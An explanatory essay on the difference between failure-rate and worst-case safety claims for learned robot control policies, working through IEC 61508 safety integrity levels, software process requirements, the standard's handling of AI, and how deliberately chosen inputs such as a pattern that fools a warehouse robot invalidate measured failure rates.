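# Failure-rate claims and worst-case claims for learned control policies: what each says and what evidence it needs

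## The two kinds of safety claim

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to control actions and is trained rather than written by hand. Developers train such policies to steer robots, drones and vehicles. When one of these machines works near people, its developer has to state in what sense the policy is safe. Two kinds of claim are common. A *distributional claim* gives the rate of dangerous failure when situations arise as often as they do in ordinary use. A *worst-case claim* is that the policy never fails dangerously in any situation in a stated set, whether chance or an adversary picks the situation. The two claims need different evidence, and a policy can satisfy one while badly violating the other.

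For example, a warehouse robot might use a learned policy to set its speed and steering near people. It might meet a person 10 times an hour and have a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. If dangerous failures happen only when a person is near, the target is equivalent to fewer than 10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter, or one in ten million. One robot running day and night would take about 114 years to have ten million encounters.

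A dangerous failure either creates a hazard itself or stops a safety function from acting. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as braking before the robot reaches a person. Whether a failure is dangerous depends on what happens to the person, even if the robot met its specification. Rushby (1993) explains in *Critical System Properties* that a system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its designers specified the wrong service.

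### A policy in a feedback loop

Several times a second the robot's policy reads the sensors and sets a speed and a steering angle, which changes what the sensors will pick up next. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, write a loop of this kind as

s(t+1) = f( s(t), π(s(t)), w(t) )

Here s(t) is the state at time t, meaning where the robot and the person are and how fast each is moving. π is the policy, and w(t) is the disturbance, which covers what the robot does not control, such as a slipping wheel or the person's next step. The function f gives the state one moment later. This formula leaves out the noise in a real robot's reading of s(t).

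Because the policy acts in a feedback loop, the sensible unit to judge is a whole encounter, not a single sensor reading. One misread camera frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, and several small steering errors can add up to a collision even if none looks serious alone.

The loop also makes the disturbances depend on the policy. Cherenson and colleagues let the distribution of w(t) depend on the state and the action. In a warehouse it very likely does, since people may give a fast robot more room than a slow one. Retraining the policy can therefore change the mix of encounters, even in the same building with the same staff.

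### Both claims in symbols

Let x stand for one encounter: the starting state and every disturbance until the person is out of range. Let F(x) = 1 if the encounter contains a dangerous failure and F(x) = 0 if it does not. The distributional claim is

P( F(x) = 1 ) ≤ p, for x ~ D

where D is the operating distribution, that is, how often each situation occurs in actual use. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. For the robot, p is 10⁻⁷. The worst-case claim contains no probability:

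F(x) = 0, for every x in X

Someone has to specify the set X, which might contain every encounter with one person who walks at up to 2 metres per second on a dry floor. If the claim is to cover an adversary, X follows from a threat model, a description of what the adversary can observe, change and choose.

Research on machine-learning safety uses both forms. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) writes the worst-case form as a contract: for every input that meets a set of assumptions, the output must meet a set of guarantees. Burton thinks nobody will prove such a contract in practice for all possible inputs, so he adds a distributional form, in which the probability of meeting the guarantees must reach an acceptance threshold. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues,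 2023) weights each of a network's errors by how often the input that causes it occurs and adds up the results. It equates the sum with the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems.

Each claim depends on an assumption about the world. The distributional claim holds only if D matches real use. If a developer estimates D from spring logs, the estimate will leave out the temporary staff who arrive in December. Burton goes further, arguing that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution of a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

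The worst-case claim depends on X containing what will happen. Burton notes that his contract needs separate arguments that its assumptions hold during operation, but he leaves those arguments aside. The distributional form of his contract has the same gap, because it computes the probability only over inputs that satisfy the assumptions. If the assumptions exclude wet floors, the probability doesn't account for collisions on wet floors.

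### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose the robot's policy handles every encounter correctly except when a person wears a certain chequered pattern. It then mistakes the person for the end of a shelf and does not slow down. In normal use the pattern appears in one encounter in a billion, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per encounter, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is a hundredth of the target. The distributional claim is therefore true, but the worst-case claim is false for any X that includes the pattern.

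Now someone discovers the pattern and prints it on a vest. If the wearer accounts for one encounter in a thousand, the robot fails dangerously 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the target. The policy has not changed and the old claim was true of D, but D no longer describes the warehouse. Bensalem and colleagues point to known attacks of this sort on deep networks. Adversarial attacks make a small, deliberate change to an input to flip the output, and backdoor attacks exploit a trigger that someone has planted in the network.

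A distributional bound rules out some failures. If the probability of failure is at most p, the policy cannot always fail on a kind of encounter that makes up more than p of the total. For the robot, this rules out always failing on any kind that occurs more than once in ten million encounters. The robot could still fail every time on a rarer kind, and an adversary can search for one.

Conversely, suppose an engineer has proved the policy safe for every encounter in X, which has one walking person and a dry floor. Suppose also that 1% of real encounters fall outside X because someone runs, two people step out together, or the floor is wet. The worst-case claim is true, but the robot still has 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 encounters an hour that the proof does not cover, or about one every ten hours. If the policy failed in all of them, its failure rate would be 100,000 times the target.

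With no failures inside X, the failure probability is

P(failure) = P(x outside X) × P(failure, given x outside X)

If 1% of encounters fall outside X, where the proof doesn't apply, the policy can fail in at most one in 100,000 of those and still meet the 10⁻⁷ target. An engineer who relies on the proof alone, and assumes the policy fails in every encounter outside X, needs an X that contains all but one in ten million encounters. Both approaches require a probability that an encounter falls outside X, which is itself a distributional claim.

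Bensalem and colleagues describe two views of safety among engineers. On the "binary" view, engineers make a system safe by finding the boundary within which it works and operating it inside that boundary. On the "probabilistic" view, which Bensalem and colleagues favour for systems with learned components, the boundary is too hard to find, so engineers should measure how likely failures are. Given the arithmetic above, the two views seem more similar than they sound, because the value of a boundary depends on how often the system crosses it.

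### Claims that lie between the two

A developer who doubts D but cannot prove anything about all of X has an intermediate option, which is to bound the failure probability for every distribution near an estimate of D:

P( F(x) = 1 ) ≤ ε, for x ~ Q, for every Q within distance β of the estimate

Control theorists call this a distributionally robust claim. With β = 0, it is an ordinary distributional claim about the estimate. If β is large enough for the condition to admit every distribution on X, the claim becomes a worst-case claim. If even one encounter in X leads to failure, the distribution containing only that encounter has a failure probability of 1, so no bound below 1 can hold.

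Cherenson and colleagues argue that methods that assume worst-case bounds and methods that assume a known distribution can both fail when the true distribution is unknown or has shifted. They propose counting near misses as failures. Suppose that moving the disturbances by at most β can change the robot's clearance from a person by at most 20 centimetres. The developer simulates encounters from the estimated distribution and counts each run as a failure unless its clearance exceeds the required minimum by more than 20 centimetres. Runs with that much clearance stay safe after the shift, so the probability of a counted failure is an upper bound on the true failure probability for every distribution within β of the estimate.

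The result depends on the measure of distance between distributions. Cherenson and colleagues use the largest distance that any part of one distribution must move to produce the other. This measure suits a change in which everybody walks slightly faster, but a large change in even a tiny share of encounters puts the new distribution beyond β, which excludes the chequered vest if the vest counts as a large change. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses the average distance instead, so a few encounters may change a great deal if the rest hardly change. An earlier framework for learned robot policies, *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), includes a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same situations. That divergence is infinite if the new distribution contains a kind of situation to which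 the old one gave probability zero, so no finite bound covers a truly novel encounter.

All of these methods need a value for the permitted distance, and the developer cannot learn from the old warehouse's data how far the new one will differ. Cherenson and colleagues assume that β is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it is not. The developer no longer has to show that D is right, but still has to show that it is nearly right, which is easier.

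The other intermediate claim is a bound that holds with stated confidence. Herceg and Antunes combine it with the robust kind. Their theorem bounds a controller's average loss, where loss is a score for how badly a run goes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the average loss under the worst nearby distribution is at most the sum of three terms: the average loss on the sample, a penalty for possible distribution shift, and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The shift penalty is larger for controllers whose loss changes sharply with disturbances, so the method favours less sensitive controllers.

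This result falls short of what the robot needs. The theorem requires a loss that changes gradually with the disturbance, whereas a count of dangerous failures jumps from 0 to 1. A developer could instead define failure as a loss above some level c, because the probability of exceeding c is at most the average loss divided by c. But to show that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁷ this way, the bound on average loss would have to be ten million times smaller than c. Herceg and Antunes also derive their computable version only for linear systems over a fixed time span, so it doesn't cover a neural network steering among people.

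### A failure probability and the confidence in it

Intermediate claims of the second kind contain two small numbers, ε and δ, which are easy to confuse. The failure probability ε concerns the robot and the warehouse, while the confidence 1 − δ concerns the evidence. More testing can raise the confidence, but it doesn't make the robot safer.

In the method of Cherenson and colleagues, δ is the chance that an unlucky set of simulated runs leads the system to wrongly certify the policy. It applies to each decision separately, and the system makes a decision at every time step, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate over many steps can be larger than δ. Bayesian statisticians give confidence a different meaning. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews an approach in which the assessor treats the unknown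 PFD as a random quantity and begins with a prior distribution of beliefs about it. After a long enough run of demands without failure, the assessor may be 95% sure that the PFD is below a bound b.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the robot's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁷ per encounter. The remaining 5% is the assessor's doubt about that bound, not the share of encounters in which the robot fails. The assessor also can't conclude that the expected failure rate is 10⁻⁷, because the statement doesn't limit the failure probability if the bound is wrong. If the policy always failed in that case, the chance of failure at the next encounter would be about 0.05. An assessor normally has reasons to think the policy would fail much less often than that even if the bound is wrong, but must include those reasons in the argument.

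The 95% confidence may account for only part of the uncertainty. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for writing safety arguments more rigorously, separates confidence that comes from the extent of testing from confidence that the statistical model behind the tests is valid and correctly applied. A hundred million simulated encounters without a dangerous failure would give excellent confidence of the first kind, but if the people in the simulator never run, that confidence applies to the wrong D.

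Worst-case claims are also uncertain. A proof about the robot relies on a model of its brakes and floor, and that model may be wrong, so the claim itself may be false. Safety engineers sometimes assign a probability to a piece of conventional software having no faults, an idea called "possible perfection". Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this idea transfers to neural networks by themselves, because failures in them are too easy to find.

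### Two meanings of "integrity"

The word *safety* makes the two claims especially easy to mix up. Part 4 of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. The chapter *Integrity* explains that the standard also defines *safety integrity* as a probability, namely that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions" within a stated period.

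In computer security, "integrity" has another meaning. The main definition in NIST's *integrity*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, is guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Rushby describes how security researchers turned this into rules about who may change what. Under one scheme, only certified procedures may alter important data, and different people must authorise the separate steps of a larger action. For the robot, such a rule might allow only the approved training process to replace the policy's weights, and require sign-off from somebody outside the training team.

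The chapter *Integrity* gives a case in which the two senses lead to different conclusions. Somebody changes a system's code in a way that alters the reliabilities of its safety functions but happens to leave the overall probability of performing them the same. Many engineers would call the system's integrity compromised, although it is unchanged by the definition in IEC 61508.

Practitioners know that the meanings of "integrity" clash. The engineer Bertrand Ricque wrote of "Integrity(not the SIL one, the true one)" in a reply to *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?* (Ladkin, 2016) on a mailing list for system-safety specialists. SIL stands for safety integrity level, one of four bands in IEC 61508. A later post, *Failure Modes in ML* (Ladkin, 2019), calls the standard's notion of integrity "rather odd" and argues that its idea of risk does not carry over to security,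 where nobody can measure the probability of an attack. Defenders therefore usually state security integrity as a worst-case claim that no one with the access granted by the threat model can alter the weights.

The wording of the safety definition adds to the confusion. "Under all the stated conditions" only specifies the circumstances in which the probability applies, but it sounds like a promise about every case. Electropedia's *safety integrity* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary adapted from a railway-signalling standard, omits the probability and defines the term as an "ability" to achieve the safety functions under all the stated conditions. A reader could easily mistake that for a worst-case claim.

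The warehouse robot can have "high integrity" and still drive into a person wearing the chequered vest. The vest alters no file, so security integrity is intact. The safety integrity figure also holds if its stated conditions do not include such a vest. A buyer who learns that the robot has "high integrity" may wrongly conclude that it withstands tampering, or that it withstands anything at all.

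## Why IEC 61508 measures safety in failures per hour

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability because its requirements start from how often people will tolerate a given harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, traces the standard to the 1980s, when industry began to replace the hard-wired relays in safety systems with programmable controllers. Many engineers objected that software was harder to check and that its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them. The current edition (IEC, 2010) replaced the first, from 1998. Manufacturers certify products to it, and committees have based sector standards on it, such as IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars.

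### From a hazard to a number

The analysis begins with the *equipment under control*, the machine that can do harm, considered without its safety systems. Analysts list its hazards, such as a heavy moving mass, and the hazardous events that could follow, such as the robot driving into a person. They estimate how often each event would happen and how bad it would be.

Each event then needs a tolerable frequency, which IEC leaves to authorities, companies and society to set. Lundteigen reports, for example, that offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, at most once in 10,000 years. She points out that setting any such threshold means indirectly accepting some deaths or injuries.

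Suppose the warehouse robot's owner tolerates one serious injury in ten million robot hours, and estimates that one collision in ten injures somebody seriously. The robot's target is then at most 10⁻⁷ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would work 876,000 hours a year. If it only just met the target, it would average nearly one collision a year and one serious injury about every 11 years.

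The next step compares the tolerable frequency with the frequency the analysts expect if nothing intervenes:

risk reduction factor = frequency without protection / tolerable frequency

In Lundteigen's example, a tank's pressure would exceed its design limit once in 5 years, but the owner tolerates this only once in 10,000 years. The frequency must fall by a factor of 2,000, so a single safety function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The owner could instead combine an electronic function that fails on at most one demand in 100 with a different kind of safety device that fails on at most one in 20, because 100 × 20 = 2,000. The risk reduction assigned to an electronic function determines its safety integrity level, and each level has a range of permitted failure rates or probabilities, which IEC calls the *target failure measure*.

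### The four levels

The ranges are as follows:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end. The PFD column applies to functions that act less than once a year on average, and the PFH column applies to functions that act more often or run continuously.

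The standard uses two measures because systems differ in how soon a failure can cause an accident. An emergency valve can stick unnoticed until the next test or emergency, so its owner needs to know the chance that it will be broken when an emergency comes. The robot meets a person every six minutes on average. If its brakes fail, someone will be in front of it very soon, so its accident rate is roughly its failure rate.

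The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A function with a PFD of 10⁻² that acts once a year would let through one accident a century, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The columns therefore roughly agree at one demand a year, where the standard switches from one to the other.

The robot has 87,600 encounters a year, so the PFH column applies, and a target of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour falls in SIL 2. A reader who looked up the equivalent figure of 10⁻⁷ per encounter in the PFD column would find it a hundred times below the lower limit of SIL 4 and wrongly conclude that the target is out of reach.

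A SIL applies to a safety function, not a machine, so "a SIL 2 robot" is imprecise. In this example, the SIL 2 function is slowing or stopping the robot before it reaches a person. Lundteigen explains that ordinary control functions fall within functional safety when safety depends on them working continuously. So if nothing except the learned policy would stop the robot, the policy is part of the SIL 2 function.

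IEC also sets the lowest failure rates anyone may claim for a single safety system, at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hourly limit equals one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. In a draft of the third edition, circulated for comment and voting in February 2025, IEC explains that these figures are what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, although simple designs may do better. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while many railway signalling functions meet it.

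The table has no row for a failure rate of zero, so a worst-case claim can support a SIL only if it is combined with the probability that an encounter falls outside X.

### Why a rate was a natural choice

A tolerable risk is already stated as a frequency, so a target in failures per hour needs no conversion. The unit also suits *random hardware failures*, which come from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large number of identical valves will stick at a fairly steady average rate. If 1,000 valves run for a year and four stick, the estimate is 4 / 8,760,000, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Before safety systems contained software, random failures were the main concern of functional safety, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems.

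Rates are also easy to combine. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures is enough to cause the accident, their rates add. Suppose the robot's brakes fail dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, its laser scanner 3 × 10⁻⁷ times and its computer hardware 10⁻⁷ times. The total is 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, so for the whole function to meet the target, the policy can make dangerous mistakes at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour.

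When several protections must all fail before anyone gets hurt, their failure probabilities multiply. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank with its existing protections is expected to explode once in 833 years, but the limit is once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFD of 0.05 reduces the expected frequency to once in 16,667 years. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the protections are independent, so that a fault in one doesn't affect the others.

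It also assumes that demands on the safety function occur independently of whether it is working. The tank's pressure rises when a control valve closes by mistake, which is no more likely on a day when the safety function is broken. Somebody who wanted the tank to burst would disable the safety function first, and the chance of failure on that demand would then be 1. The assumption is reasonable for wear, weather and honest mistakes, but it fails for the robot once somebody puts on the chequered vest to be invisible to it.

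### Failures that do not come from wear

Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are *systematic failures*, which have a fixed cause in the specification, design, manufacture or operating procedures and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Replacing the part with an identical one doesn't help, because only a change to the design or procedure removes the cause. ISO/IEC describes how functional safety shifted its focus towards these failures as software took over safety functions.

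A learned policy's own mistakes are systematic. If its weights are fixed, the same sequence of sensor readings produces the same actions. So if one robot mistakes a chequered pattern for the end of a shelf, every robot with those weights will make the same mistake when it receives the same readings.

Systematic failures can still have a rate, because the conditions that trigger them occur at random. The chequered pattern causes 10⁻⁸ failures an hour in ordinary use, but that rate depends on the warehouse as much as on the policy. A brake moved to a similar building will usually fail about as often as before, whereas the policy's failure rate could rise by orders of magnitude if the staff there wear chequered jackets.

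### What the standard requires of software

IEC 61508 requires a calculated failure rate for hardware. For software, it instead requires developers to use prescribed methods, which become stricter as the SIL rises. A "SIL 2" certificate therefore doesn't mean that somebody has shown the software to fail less than once in a million hours, though buyers commonly misread it that way.

Even for hardware, IEC 61508 supplements the calculation with a minimum redundancy requirement, which Lundteigen describes as a restraint on trust in optimistic figures. Controllers usually count as complex devices, because nobody can be sure of knowing all the ways they can fail. Under the route she describes, a complex device can be used alone in a SIL 2 function only if at least 90% of its failures are harmless or quickly detected. If the share is between 60% and 90%, the design must tolerate one fault, which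 usually means adding a second device.

Part 3 of the standard covers software. Developers write a specification, divide the design into modules, write the code, and test each module and the assembled system against what they specified. Tables list further techniques for each SIL. Programming languages with strict type checking are "highly recommended" at all four levels, as are certified tools. Automated checking for error-prone language features is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why.

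The standard grades the outcome of such measures as *systematic capability*, on a scale from 1 to 4. A component's grade expresses the confidence that systematic failures will not keep it from meeting the corresponding SIL, which is the level a safety function requires. Neither the SIL nor the systematic capability is a measurement of how often the software fails.

In the 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but in the same sentence it allows a developer to claim that a safety function has achieved its target failure measure if the developer has met all the requirements of the standard. A developer who met them could claim fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour for the robot without anyone having measured how often the software fails.

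### The dispute over process evidence

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that a safety function cannot meet its required failure rate if its software fails more often than that. The software therefore inherits a numerical requirement along with its SIL, but the standard does not ask anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it, which they call an apparent oddity. They think developers should demonstrate this routinely, but know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

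An annex to Part 7 offers a statistical method for software that already has a record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood found it sparse and in places misleading. They report that some developers count the hours their software has run and conclude that it qualifies for SIL 3, without checking that the new use will have the same distribution of inputs as the old one. IEC has revised the annex for the third edition, with new explanations and examples.

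A more basic objection is that good process may not produce good software at all. Ladkin (2005) wrote in *Taking Software Seriously* that nobody had ever shown a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. He was mainly criticising schemes that grade how well a company organises its software work. IEC 61508 also prescribes specific techniques, so his objection applies only partly, but it does apply to the standard's failure rates. SIL 2 permits one-tenth the failure rate of SIL 1, yet neither the standard's tables nor its supporters offer data showing that the extra measures lower the real rate by that much.

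IEC justifies its process measures by citing experience and judgement gained in industry. Lundteigen argues that a SIL helps an engineer choose an architecture, a programming language or a test procedure, while a target rate is little help. She adds that calculated rates leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data, so they shouldn't be the only requirement.

Ladkin himself provides some evidence that particular methods reduce faults. He and three colleagues agreed that good practice at the time left fewer than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The British company Praxis, which used mathematical specification and checking, recorded 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a system for landing helicopters on ships and 0.04 in a smart-card project. Ladkin thinks such methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error.

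Prevention matters most for faults that testing is unlikely to reveal. Ladkin cites Edward Adams's analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that were each expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Measuring the failure rate directly also takes a long time. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, the robot would need to run for about three million hours without a failure to support its target with 95% confidence.

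These replies justify the measures but not the number. The helicopter system had about 27,000 lines of code, so 0.22 defects per thousand lines means roughly six defects. That count does not show whether the defects would cause a failure every week or every 5,000 years, or whether any of the failures would be dangerous. The criticism therefore holds for the inference from "the developer met all the requirements" to "the target is achieved".

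In practice the two sides want similar evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood say that statistics alone are rarely enough to establish confidence in software, and that an assessor usually also needs to know how the software works internally and how well it meets its requirements. For conventional software, an assessor can treat a good development process as a reason to expect few faults, and check that expectation against the operating record.

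### Why the measures fit trained networks badly

The first half of that combination is much weaker for a trained network. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse, and he counts most trained networks as black boxes. Statistical evaluation could in theory replace those techniques, but he describes its use for safety-related software as controversial.

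Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all. ISO/IEC puts it more cautiously: established functional-safety standards do not treat the use of AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Lundteigen bases her reading on four properties that Part 3 expects of software, each of which is hard to show for the robot's policy:

- **Correct specification.** The training data specify the policy only implicitly. Nobody has written down what a person looks like in every posture, coat and light.
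- **Freedom from design faults.** A reviewer can read code line by line, but reading a million weights would not reveal that a chequered pattern looks like a shelf.
- **Simplicity.** The standard restricts designs so that engineers can understand and fully verify them. A large network is neither simple nor transparent.
- **Predictable behaviour.** The policy may respond well to situations outside its training data, or it may respond in a way that nobody expected.

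Developers can still apply the prescribed techniques to the program that runs the network. They can write it in a strictly typed language, check it automatically and compile it with a certified tool. This helps ensure that the computer multiplies the weights correctly. But if the weights encode the mistake about the chequered pattern, the program will reproduce it. Module testing has a similar problem, because no one specified what each layer of the network should do.

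ISO/IEC attributes much of the risk to the training data. A model trained on data that miss important cases will be wrong about those cases. Adding data mostly from common situations can make this worse by steering the model away from behaviour that is rare but real. Ten thousand more hours of ordinary aisle traffic might improve the robot's average performance but make it worse at noticing someone who kneels behind a pallet. If the policy continues to learn in service, its behaviour also drifts from what its developers tested.

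Developers could instead adopt measures suited to training, such as rules for collecting data and checking its coverage. ISO/IEC gives an example of extending the existing catalogue of measures this way. But IEC defends its measures for conventional software by citing industrial experience, and industry has far less experience with trained networks in safety functions. A developer of a learned policy therefore needs a measured failure rate more than a developer of conventional software does, although the standard doesn't require either to measure one.

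### AI in the technical report and the third edition

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is purely informative, which means that it contains advice and no requirements. It classifies a use of AI in two ways. The *usage level* depends on what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | The policy alone decides when to brake for a person |
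| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | A network warns a technician of brake wear |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development; in B1 the resulting function can make automated decisions, in B2 it cannot | A network helps engineers to write the braking software (B1) |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The policy's driving style changes how often a separate stop function must act |
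| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network in a sealed-off program sorts photographs of the shelves |

A policy at level A1 is part of the SIL 2 function. If a separate conventional system does the stopping instead, the policy moves to level C and the SIL 2 requirement applies to that system.

The *technology class* depends on how far the AI can satisfy the properties that functional safety requires. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. A deep network that steers near people would be hard to fit into class I, for the reasons Lundteigen gives.

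Ladkin doubts that the report's description of an AI system fits control. The report describes a model that holds the learned knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, for instance to make a prediction. He contrasts this with an F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls through a feedback loop. An adaptive controller like this sends commands to the machine and can influence its model only by acting on the world and sensing the result. Ladkin concedes that prediction is just one of the outputs the report allows, which weakens the objection. A fixed policy could also count as the report's "model", with the program that runs it as the "algorithm". The feedback loop is still a problem for an assessor, who has to judge whole encounters rather than single outputs.

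The third edition of IEC 61508 will add the technology classes to the standard, and the 2025 draft of Part 4 defines them. The circulated draft of Part 1 applies to class I software without further requirements, and to class II software only in combination with further requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no such option for class III. The draft does allow the SIL concept to apply to hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a class III policy, even though the SIL would not cover the policy's decisions.

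ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned series of technical specifications that builds on TR 5469 and is meant to guide developers who put AI into safety functions. A joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. The series was still in draft in 2026. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains application examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April. Until the committees finish the series, the class II route depends on an incomplete set of requirements.

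The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, for formal approval on 1 June 2026. It closed the final vote on Part 1 on 13 November, when the 2010 edition was still the published one. On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Developers who need to comply should check IEC's website for publication and compare the published wording with the draft provisions described here.

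### Deliberate interference

The arithmetic behind the SIL tables assumes that nobody picks the robot's inputs to make it fail, but Ladkin and Littlewood note that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already requires analysts to consider security. The 2025 draft of Part 1 requires them to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, at every relevant stage of the system's life. IEC calls protective measures essential if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk.

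The draft does not specify those measures. It refers readers to the IEC 62443 series for requirements and guidance on the security of industrial control systems, and to IEC TR 63069 for guidance on coordinating safety with security. The scope statement in the 2025 draft mentions malevolent action arising from a "cybersecurity risk". The later text that went to the final vote uses "security risk", a broader term that seems to include physical tricks such as the chequered vest.

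An analyst who lists the vest as a hazard must then decide how to handle it, apart from any legal duties concerning malicious interference. If the policy fails whenever it meets the vest, a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour allows an average of one encounter every 114 years for a single robot, or one about every 14 months for a fleet of 100, even if the robots never fail in any other way. The analyst would have to be confident that hardly anyone will try to trigger the failure, and no record of past wear or accidents can justify that confidence.

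Passwords, network barriers and signed software updates also do little to help, because the vest does not alter the robot's computer. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a section on resilience to malicious inputs, including attacks on AI models, but it is an informative report, so it cannot require developers to build systems that withstand such inputs.

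## Choosing which claim a hazard needs

A developer can choose between a failure-rate claim and a worst-case claim by asking whether someone might choose inputs to make the policy fail. Weather and wear change the inputs regardless of how the policy would respond, so a failure rate is meaningful for those hazards. If an attacker is looking for inputs that cause failures, a rate measured in ordinary use no longer applies, and the developer needs a worst-case claim.

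The developer goes through these steps for each hazard:

1. Describe the dangerous failure as something an observer could see, such as "the robot is still moving when it touches a person".
2. List the inputs that could cause it and where each one enters: the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the model file.
3. For each input, ask what could select it, and find the matching claim in the table below.
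4. If more than one thing could select the same input, write a claim for each.
5. Estimate how often encounters fall outside the set X of each worst-case claim, and treat them as failures unless other evidence covers them.
6. Repeat the steps when the policy changes, the site changes, or somebody publishes a way to fool the policy.

| What selects the input | Example on the robot | Claim needed |
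|---|---|---|
| An indifferent environment | Low sun dazzles the camera | Distributional |
| People who adapt to the machine without meaning harm | Staff learn that the robot gives way, and cut in front of it | Distributional, measured after people have adapted |
| An attacker on the sensors or surroundings | Somebody puts chequered vests in the staff lockers | Worst-case, over everything the threat model allows |
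| An attacker on the training data or model files | A contractor mislabels training images | Worst-case, over the changes the attacker could make to the policy |

A robot might encounter a chequered pattern by chance, on a visitor's jacket, or because somebody has planted a vest with that pattern. The developer counts chance encounters in the failure rate but needs a worst-case claim for the planted vest.

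### Environments and people that mean no harm

A failure-rate claim is enough for glare, though a proof covering every angle of the sun would be welcome. The sun's angle does not depend on how well the policy copes with glare, so if glare affected 2% of encounters last year, it will probably affect about 2% next year. The developer can therefore measure how often the policy fails and state a rate.

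People's habits are also measurable, but they change in response to the robot. Suppose the policy fails in 5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters in which someone cuts closely in front of the robot, and in 10⁻⁸ of all others. In the first month 1% of encounters are close crossings, so the failure probability is

0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

This meets the target of 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Staff then learn that the robot always gives way, and close crossings rise to 10%. The failure probability becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the target, although the policy and the building have not changed.

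A distributional claim still suits this hazard, because nobody is searching for failures and staff habits usually settle. The developer can measure the operating distribution once staff are used to the robot, or state the conditions under which the claim holds. In this example, the robot meets the target as long as close crossings make up at most 1.8% of encounters, which the owner can check from the robot's logs.

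### Why attack frequency is not a failure rate

By chance, the chequered pattern turns up in one encounter in 10⁹. If somebody knows that it fools the robot, it turns up whenever that person presents it. Let q be the share of encounters in which somebody does so. The policy always fails on the pattern, so

P(failure) = q + (1 − q) × 10⁻⁹

The robot no longer meets its target once q exceeds about 10⁻⁷, and it fails in every encounter when q = 1. A person chooses q and can raise it from 0 to 1 for an afternoon.

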